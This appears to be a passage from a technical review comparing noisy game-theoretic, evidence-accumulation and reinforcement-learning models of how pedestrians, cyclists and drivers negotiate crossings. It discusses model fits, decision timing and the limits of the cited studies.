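Mohammadi and Kalantari applied the dual accumulator model to cyclists and drivers at an unsignalised junction in Gothenburg, Sweden, where drivers should give way. Sensor recordings from 14 days in June 2019 yielded 156 encounters. The cyclist went first in 61% of them, and 28% involved taxi or lorry drivers, whom the study classes as professional.

The study compares the game only with logit models, so it cannot test whether noise improves on Nash equilibrium. Its results show how much changing the payoffs can matter under the same noisy solution concept.

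| Model | Inputs | Parameters | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Difference in arrival times | 2 | 195.9 |
| Dual accumulator | Difference in arrival times | 3 | 197.5 |
| Logit | Difference in arrival times, type of driver | 3 | 193.3 |
| Dual accumulator | Difference in arrival times, type of driver | 4 | 150.3 |
| Logit | Six variables, including pedalling and head turns | 6 | 170.2 |

The game was no better than the logit model when the difference in arrival times was the only input. Adding the type of driver hardly helped the logit model but improved the game by 47 points, so that it did better than a logit model that also included whether the cyclist was pedalling or looking at the car.

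Mohammadi and Kalantari attribute this to the game's better account of how people decide. A simpler explanation is that the two models use driver type differently. In the logit model, a professional driver shifts the cyclist's odds by the same amount in every encounter. In the game, driver type multiplies the risk, which is one divided by the difference in arrival times, so it matters most when the driver and cyclist would arrive almost together. A logit model with the same interaction might have improved as much, but they didn't try one.

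The payoffs are also hard to interpret as what people want. The formulas subtract the cyclist's arrival time from the car's, so the difference is negative when the car would arrive first. As printed, they then make the risk negative too, which turns a conflict into a gain for both players. The code may handle these cases differently, but if it does not, the game fits the data with payoffs that nobody could have.

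### Pedestrians meeting cyclists, and drivers turning at lights

In 2022, Alsaleh and Sayed tested whether cyclists and pedestrians play Nash equilibrium when they meet in shared spaces. They modelled the encounters as a Markov game, in which both players choose at every step and their choices determine the situation at the next. They estimated one version that assumes Nash equilibrium and another that assumes logit quantal response equilibrium, in which choices are noisy. According to Kalantari and colleagues, the noisy version predicted people's paths more accurately, and Alsaleh and Sayed suggested that this might be because Nash equilibrium does not allow for suboptimal behaviour.

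This comparison is more relevant than the Leeds experiment to games played step by step, because it covers movement over time as well as who went first. The result may not apply to cars, though, because a cyclist and a pedestrian can both be hurt and so are more evenly matched than a driver and a pedestrian.

*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) compares 25 models of drivers at a busy junction with traffic lights. Its data cover 3,913 road users and 43,765 decisions, far more than any of the crossing studies. It focuses on drivers turning left across oncoming traffic or right on red, who have to find a gap much as they would without lights. Pedestrians affect the drivers' payoffs but are not players.

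Each game has two levels. A driver first chooses a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting, and then a path and speed. A new game starts every second and covers the next five seconds. Because a driver cannot consider every path that another car might take, the models assume that drivers imagine only a sample. In the simplest version they imagine one typical path for each manoeuvre, and in another they add the extreme paths that the lane and the car's speed allow.

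The 25 models come from three families, two based on level-k reasoning with noisy choice and one on Nash equilibrium with noisy errors. In the best-fitting model, drivers choose manoeuvres according to a pure Nash equilibrium with noisy errors, and they consider typical and extreme paths. The equilibrium describes what drivers are trying to do, and mistakes make them depart from it. The result therefore suggests that drivers coordinate on an equilibrium but carry it out imperfectly, which does not support abandoning equilibrium.

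The Leeds study did not include that kind of model. It could also describe the street crossings well, since a convention that pedestrians go first at a zebra crossing, with occasional exceptions, matches the 76% of pedestrians who went first.

Sarkar and Czarnecki also found that the situation significantly affected how well each model performed. The best model for one kind of turn may not be the best for another, which is a further reason for caution in applying one junction's ranking to another.

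Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts*, built a noisy game in which two road users choose again every 1.3 seconds over 4 seconds. They compared level-k players who choose noisily with an approximate equilibrium, in which players settle for an action that is almost the best. They looked at the kinds of behaviour each produces, such as claiming one's right of way and then backing down. They ran the comparison only in simulation, on one encounter between a pedestrian and a car and another between two cars, so it does not show which is closer to real behaviour.

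None of these studies fitted a noisy step-by-step game to drivers and pedestrians. The Sequential Chicken experiments came closest, but their random moves did not depend on the payoffs. The noisy models fitted to drivers and pedestrians mostly reduce each encounter to one choice, or to two separate choices in the Hong Kong study.

### Separating noise from better payoffs

The design of the Leeds study, with two payoff tables and two solutions, is the right one for separating the two effects. The improvement in log-likelihood over the baseline, which measures fit without any penalty for parameters, divides like this:

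| Change | Improvement in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Dual accumulator in place of mixed equilibrium, original payoffs | 66 |
| Revised payoffs in place of original, mixed equilibrium | −287 |
| Both changes together | 355 |

Noise alone improves the fit to observed crossings a little, and the revised payoffs alone make it much worse, but together they improve it a great deal. The revised payoffs contain the information about right of way, but in the mixed equilibrium it shifts predicted behavior in the wrong direction. Under noisy choice, pedestrians respond sensibly to their own payoffs, so the same information improves the fit.

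People's errors therefore don't explain the whole improvement. Some of it comes from taking the type of crossing into account, and some from replacing a solution in which players' choices don't depend on their own payoffs. A pure equilibrium chosen by right of way would have both advantages, so finding out what noisy expectations about the other player add would require a comparison with such a model, fitted with some allowance for errors.

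Testing the models on unseen data would also help, and it would not require new participants. In the Leeds experiment, each pair completed two blocks of 20 trials with the same conditions in a random order. The researchers could estimate the parameters from the first block and predict the second, which would show how much of the winning model's advantage over the logit model came from fitting noise. They could also leave out one time gap and predict it from the others.

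A new experiment could go further by changing what one player stands to gain, because the models then disagree about the direction of the response and not just its size. Suppose researchers paid pedestrians for each second they saved in one block of trials, and told drivers about it. In the running example, this could double the pedestrian's loss from waiting, from 4 seconds to 8 if the driver goes and from 6 to 12 if both hesitate. The predictions, with λ = 0.1 for the noisy model, are these:

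| Model | Pedestrian crosses | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 27%, no change | Falls from 86% to 73% |
| Pure equilibrium chosen by right of way | No change | No change |
| Quantal response equilibrium | Rises from 14% to 27% | Rises from 43% to 50% |

Better payoff estimates could not fix a model that predicts a change in the wrong direction. The linked simulators are well suited to testing the direction because researchers can change the payment while holding the gap and the crossing constant, which they cannot do on a street.

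## Time and perception, which noisy choice leaves out

The models in these tests predict who goes first but not when the pedestrian steps off the kerb, which can matter just as much. Suppose a car is four seconds away and the pedestrian needs three seconds to cross. A pedestrian who leaves at once clears the lane with a second to spare, while one who hesitates for two seconds is still in the road when the car arrives, but a one-shot game treats both as the same choice to cross.

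Noisy choice also leaves out what people do before they commit. Pedestrians slow down near the kerb, drivers brake harder than they need to so that somebody will cross, and both keep adjusting as they watch each other. The dual accumulator builds up a preference step by step, but in the Leeds experiment its steps barely matched the time pedestrians took.

### Fresh noise at every moment

Letting both players make a new noisy choice every fraction of a second would add time to the model, but the predictions would then depend on the interval the modeller picks. In the running example with λ = 0.1, the pedestrian crosses with a probability of 14.2% in a single choice. If the payoffs stay the same and the pedestrian chooses again every tenth of a second, 78% of pedestrians will have stepped out after one second, compared with 54% if they choose every fifth of a second.

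If a pedestrian walking towards the kerb also chooses a pace every tenth of a second, with a 60% probability of full speed and a 40% probability of a slower pace, successive choices differ 48% of the time. The pedestrian then changes pace almost five times a second, which real pedestrians don't do.

The noise also cancels out over time. In three seconds, 96% of these pedestrians would choose full speed between 13 and 23 times out of 30, so nearly all of them would reach the kerb at about the same moment. Real pedestrians' arrival times vary more, because somebody who is hesitant now will probably still be hesitant a second later.

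*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) criticizes the logit rule, which AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality, for treating a person's choices as independent draws. People tend to act the same way each time they are in the same state, perhaps because of a lasting bias or muscle memory. The paper instead assigns probabilities to whole policies, meaning rules for what to do in every situation. An observer then works out from a person's actions which policy that person is probably following.

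### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

Psychologists have a different account, which they developed for simple laboratory decisions. In an evidence accumulation model, a person gathers noisy evidence and acts only when the total reaches a threshold. The standard version is the drift-diffusion model:

dD = v dt + σ dW

Here D is the evidence so far, v is the drift (the average rate at which evidence builds up) and σ dW is the random noise in each instant. The pedestrian decides to cross when D reaches a, and to wait when D reaches −a. A single burst of noise changes D only slightly, so the pedestrian does not keep changing their mind.

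When the drift is constant and D starts at zero, the model has a simple solution:

Chance of crossing = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/σ²))

Average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/σ²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first formula is the logit rule again. If the drift is proportional to the difference in payoffs, the accumulator gives the same choice probabilities as a noisy-choice model and also predicts how long each choice takes. The table uses the running example's λ of 0.1 for the lower threshold. The threshold and noise are invented values, chosen to give plausible decision times.

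| Advantage of the better action | Lower threshold (a = 1) | Higher threshold (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Chosen 52% of the time, after 1.0 s | Chosen 55% of the time, after 4.0 s |
| 10 seconds | Chosen 73% of the time, after 0.9 s | Chosen 88% of the time, after 3.0 s |
| 40 seconds | Chosen 98% of the time, after 0.5 s | Chosen over 99% of the time, after 1.0 s |

Decisions between nearly equal options take longest, and a more cautious person decides better but more slowly. Doubling the decision threshold has the same effect on choices as doubling λ. A researcher who records only who went first therefore cannot tell whether someone chooses well because they judge traffic accurately or because they take longer to decide.

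On a street, the evidence changes while the person is deciding, so most traffic models let the drift follow the car's time to arrival. When a car yields, this predicts an unusual pattern in which pedestrians cross either early or late. Some go while the car is still far away. As it gets nearer, the evidence turns against crossing. The remaining pedestrians go once the car has nearly stopped and its time to arrival has lengthened again.

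Crossing times form two clusters. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, analysed 7,200 trials in which 60 people in a virtual street could cross between two cars. Some crossed early, and more did so when the gap was longer. When the second car yielded, others crossed as it approached a standstill.

Response times can also distinguish between models that fit the same choices. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, found that drivers turning left across traffic took longer to respond when the time gap was larger. A larger gap is stronger evidence for going, so a simple accumulator predicts faster responses. A model with a fixed threshold could fit which gaps the drivers accepted, but fitting their response times as well required a threshold that falls as the gap closes, which makes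 people decide sooner when time is short.

### The state of the evidence

*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation to traffic. Seven of them compared accumulation models with fixed-threshold models, in which a person reacts as soon as a perceptual cue becomes strong enough. Five favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement and one favoured the threshold. The study that favoured the threshold is one of the closest to an unsignalised crossing, since it concerned pedestrians and yielding vehicles. However, it reused an accumulation model from earlier work without refitting it, which put that model at a disadvantage.

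Comparisons with other kinds of model, including regressions and neural networks, gave mixed results. The support also comes from a small group of researchers, since 23 of the 28 publications share an author with the review, and several reuse the same data. Only ten tested an accumulation model on data not used to fit it.

More importantly for this report, accumulation models seldom include two decision-makers. Two of the publications deal with interacting road users, and only Markkula and colleagues' model treats both the pedestrian and the driver as decision-makers. Most of the others treat the approaching car as an input, as the gap acceptance formula does. Accumulation models therefore include the timing that noisy games lack, but they usually omit the mutual dependence between road users' choices that led researchers to game theory.

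Bontje and colleagues cite a study that suggests how the two could fit together. In it, Ma and colleagues recorded brain activity during crossing decisions. The recordings agreed better with a drift based on the expected benefit of crossing than with one based on time to arrival alone.

### Adding the other road user

*A Utility Maximization Model of Pedestrian and Driver Interactions* (Lin, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021) uses evidence accumulation to model movement as well as the decision to cross. Its pedestrians can change speed by half a metre or one metre per second, and each change takes 0.3 seconds. A pedestrian compares every possible change with keeping the current speed, and makes a change only when the accumulated evidence for it passes a threshold. This removes the jitter, because keeping the current speed is the default.

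Lin and colleagues' road users assume that everyone else will keep moving as they are. Markkula and colleagues replaced this with reasoning about the other person. In their model, the value of an action a is an average over what the other might do:

V(a) = Σ P(b given a) × V(a if the other does b)

The sum runs over the other road user's possible behaviours b, which are passing first and passing second. A logit rule gives the probability of each behaviour, based on how good it would be for the other road user and how that road user has been moving. Each road user therefore still models the other's choice as noisy. Because the probabilities depend on a, both reason much as the leader does in a noisy leader-follower game. They repeat this reasoning many times a second, and neither solves for an equilibrium.

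Markkula and colleagues started from five behaviours that observers had documented. Drivers who refuse to yield speed up, and drivers who yield brake early and stop short of the crossing. Pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a yielding car, slow down before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding, and set off before a yielding car has fully stopped. The researchers added components to a basic model and checked which behaviours each version could produce.

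| Version of the model | What it could produce |
|---|---|
| Each road user looks half a second ahead | Pedestrians slow down for a yielding car and set off before it stops |
| The same, with inference about the other's intentions | In some versions, pedestrians also slow down for a car that is not yielding |
| Road users value the longer future and consider how their own actions affect the other | Both behaviours towards yielding cars, plus drivers stopping short and, weakly, drivers speeding up |
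| Noisy perception added | Pedestrians slow down for a car that is not yielding |
| Running estimates of the other's position and speed, and accumulation, added | Two clusters of crossing times |

A driver who has already slowed enough to yield gains nothing in the next half second by braking harder to stop short. But looking several seconds ahead, the driver can see that harder braking makes crossing more attractive to the pedestrian, who will then go sooner and clear the road. A static game has a single "yield" action, so it cannot represent the difference between stopping short and slowing just enough.

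The effect of noise also depends on where it is added. When Markkula and colleagues added it directly to the pedestrian's valuation of each action, walking speed fluctuated with no sign of hesitation. Pedestrians slowed down when the noise was instead in their perception of the car.

The running example's payoffs help to explain this. Suppose a pedestrian needs three seconds to cross and their best guess is that the car will arrive in four. If it is equally likely to arrive in 2.5 seconds or 5.5, crossing has an even chance of a conflict and loses the pedestrian 20 seconds on average, compared with 4 for waiting. Uncertainty makes people careful because the harm from a car arriving 1.5 seconds early far outweighs any benefit from its arriving 1.5 seconds late.

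Markkula and colleagues also tested their model by simulating the Leeds experiment, which used linked simulators. The model predicted well how the time gap and the zebra crossing affected who went first, although they had not fitted it to the experiment's trials. However, they discarded parameter settings that left someone stuck for 20 seconds, which rarely happens to real people. They did not compare the model's predictions with those of the five models that Kalantari and colleagues had fitted to the same experiment, so it is not clear which does better.

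Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that different mechanisms might explain the same behaviour. In their model, drivers speed up less than real ones do, and everyone travels in a straight line. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) takes a different approach to two drivers merging. Its drivers respond to perceived risk and to each other's communication, and it does not assume they are rational.

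### Learning to cross under human limits

Another approach specifies what people want and what limits them, then uses a computer to find the resulting behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a simulated agent tries actions repeatedly and learns which ones earn the most reward. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) trained a simulated pedestrian and driver together in this way, so that each learned to respond to the other.

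Both agents earn up to 40 points for getting past the crossing, minus half a point for each second they take, and lose 40 in a collision. A driver who fails to yield to a nearby pedestrian loses 30. The researchers then added human limits. With visual limits, each agent sees the other imprecisely, and the pedestrian sees things less clearly when not looking at them. With motor limits, the pedestrian can change speed only from one step to the next, which takes effort, and the car's acceleration lags behind what the driver intends.

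The data came from a staggered zebra crossing in Leeds. The researchers kept only encounters between one pedestrian and one car, which left 34 pairs, each followed for six seconds. They compared four versions of the model with a neural network trained to copy the recorded actions.

| Model | Average position error | Error at the end | Overall mismatch (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that copies recorded actions | 5.92 m | 11.54 m | 3.92 |
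| No human limits | 5.17 m | 11.79 m | 3.57 |
| Visual limits only | 4.60 m | 11.36 m | 3.28 |
| Motor limits only | 5.61 m | 9.41 m | 3.19 |
| Both | 2.87 m | 5.41 m | 2.42 |

Without motor limits, the pedestrian could dash across without penalty, so the car never went first. With motor limits, the car sometimes went first or braked for the pedestrian, although it braked too early and too sharply. Adding visual limits softened the braking. Motor limits alone made the average position error slightly worse than no limits, and only combining motor and visual limits reduced it substantially.

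The best version still reproduces individual encounters poorly. Its average error is nearly three metres, about the width of a traffic lane, and it usually had the pedestrian go first in encounters where the real car had gone first. It kept its advantage when the researchers fitted on two thirds of the data and tested on the rest, but they had divided the data into two-second pieces, so parts of one encounter may have been in both sets.

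### A pedestrian for driving simulators

In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained only the pedestrian, but in much busier traffic. They used CARLA, a simulator for testing automated vehicles. The pedestrian crosses roads with up to four lanes and chooses every 0.3 seconds whether to stop, walk, run or step back. It notices at most two approaching vehicles in each lane, judges their distance imprecisely and takes about a third of a second to carry out a change of action.

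The trained pedestrian showed all ten behaviours that the researchers had collected from earlier studies. It hesitated more in dense traffic, accepted longer gaps more often, sometimes turned back after stepping out and tended to cross busy roads lane by lane. It also ran more as traffic grew denser, but this effect was slight and statistically weak.

Many of these trends would appear in any agent that wants to cross and avoids cars. The study includes no version of the model without the human limits, so it cannot show that the limits produced the trends. In one of the ten, the simulated pedestrian waited long enough that it accepted a gap it had earlier refused, but the evidence that real pedestrians grow impatient is mixed.

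In 10,000 attempts, the pedestrian crossed successfully 82.3% of the time, gave up waiting to cross within a minute 10.2% of the time and was in a collision 7.5% of the time. CARLA's standard pedestrian collided in 23.3% of attempts. The improvement is large, but a person who crossed two roads a day at the lower rate would be hit about once a week. The collisions happened partly because the simulated drivers did not give way to pedestrians during training. The model therefore covers how the pedestrian adapts to traffic but not how drivers respond to the pedestrian.

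On a map it had not trained on, the pedestrian crossed about as often but collided in 9.5% of attempts. Further training there raised successful crossings to 86.3% and lowered collisions to 8.2%. In a third environment, with slower traffic and drivers who yielded more, further training made the pedestrian cross more directly and run or step back less. A game with fixed payoffs would also need new estimates for each place, but not more training.

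### What the extra detail costs

The noisy game that fitted Kalantari's street data best had three parameters. Bontje and colleagues found accumulation models with up to about twenty, some of which have interchangeable effects. In a model with a single threshold, for example, starting closer to the threshold has the same effect as lowering it. Half of the 28 publications fitted one set of parameters to everyone's pooled data, and that set may not describe any individual.

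Markkula and colleagues tested a grid of settings, up to 100,000 for the most complex versions without noise, instead of fitting in the usual sense. Wang, Dogar and Markkula fitted only eight numbers to human data, but had to train two neural networks first. When they tried to estimate more, such as the penalty for time spent, training took much longer and became less stable.

Predictions also become harder to trace to the payoffs behind them. In the running example, the table counts a conflict as a loss of 40 seconds for the pedestrian, and anyone can change that number and solve two equations again. In the CARLA model, a collision instead of a safe crossing lowers the reward by 160 points, and each second lowers it by 0.2, which suggests that a collision is as bad as 800 seconds of delay. But training also gives less weight to later rewards, so delay matters more than these numbers suggest.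 The pedestrian's actual trade-off can be seen only in its behaviour, and changing a reward means training it again.

### When the simpler game is enough

A two-by-two game with noisy choice is enough to predict which way a change in the rules or payoffs will shift behavior, such as whether a fine for drivers makes pedestrians step out more. It also suits a study whose only data are counts of who went first. Cautious and clear-sighted pedestrians can produce the same counts, so most of a detailed model's parameters would remain undetermined.

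Researchers who also have crossing times could take a smaller step by keeping the payoff table, letting the difference in expected payoffs set the drift of an accumulator, and estimating a threshold from the times. By the formulas above, the choices would still follow the logit rule as long as the drift stayed constant. None of the studies described here fitted such a model to both players in a payoff table.

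Simulation tests of automated vehicles must also include people who hesitate, turn back or set off late, because a wrong response is dangerous at those moments. A vehicle that must choose how hard to brake needs to predict how the pedestrian will interpret the braking, and a game with a single "yield" action cannot provide that prediction.
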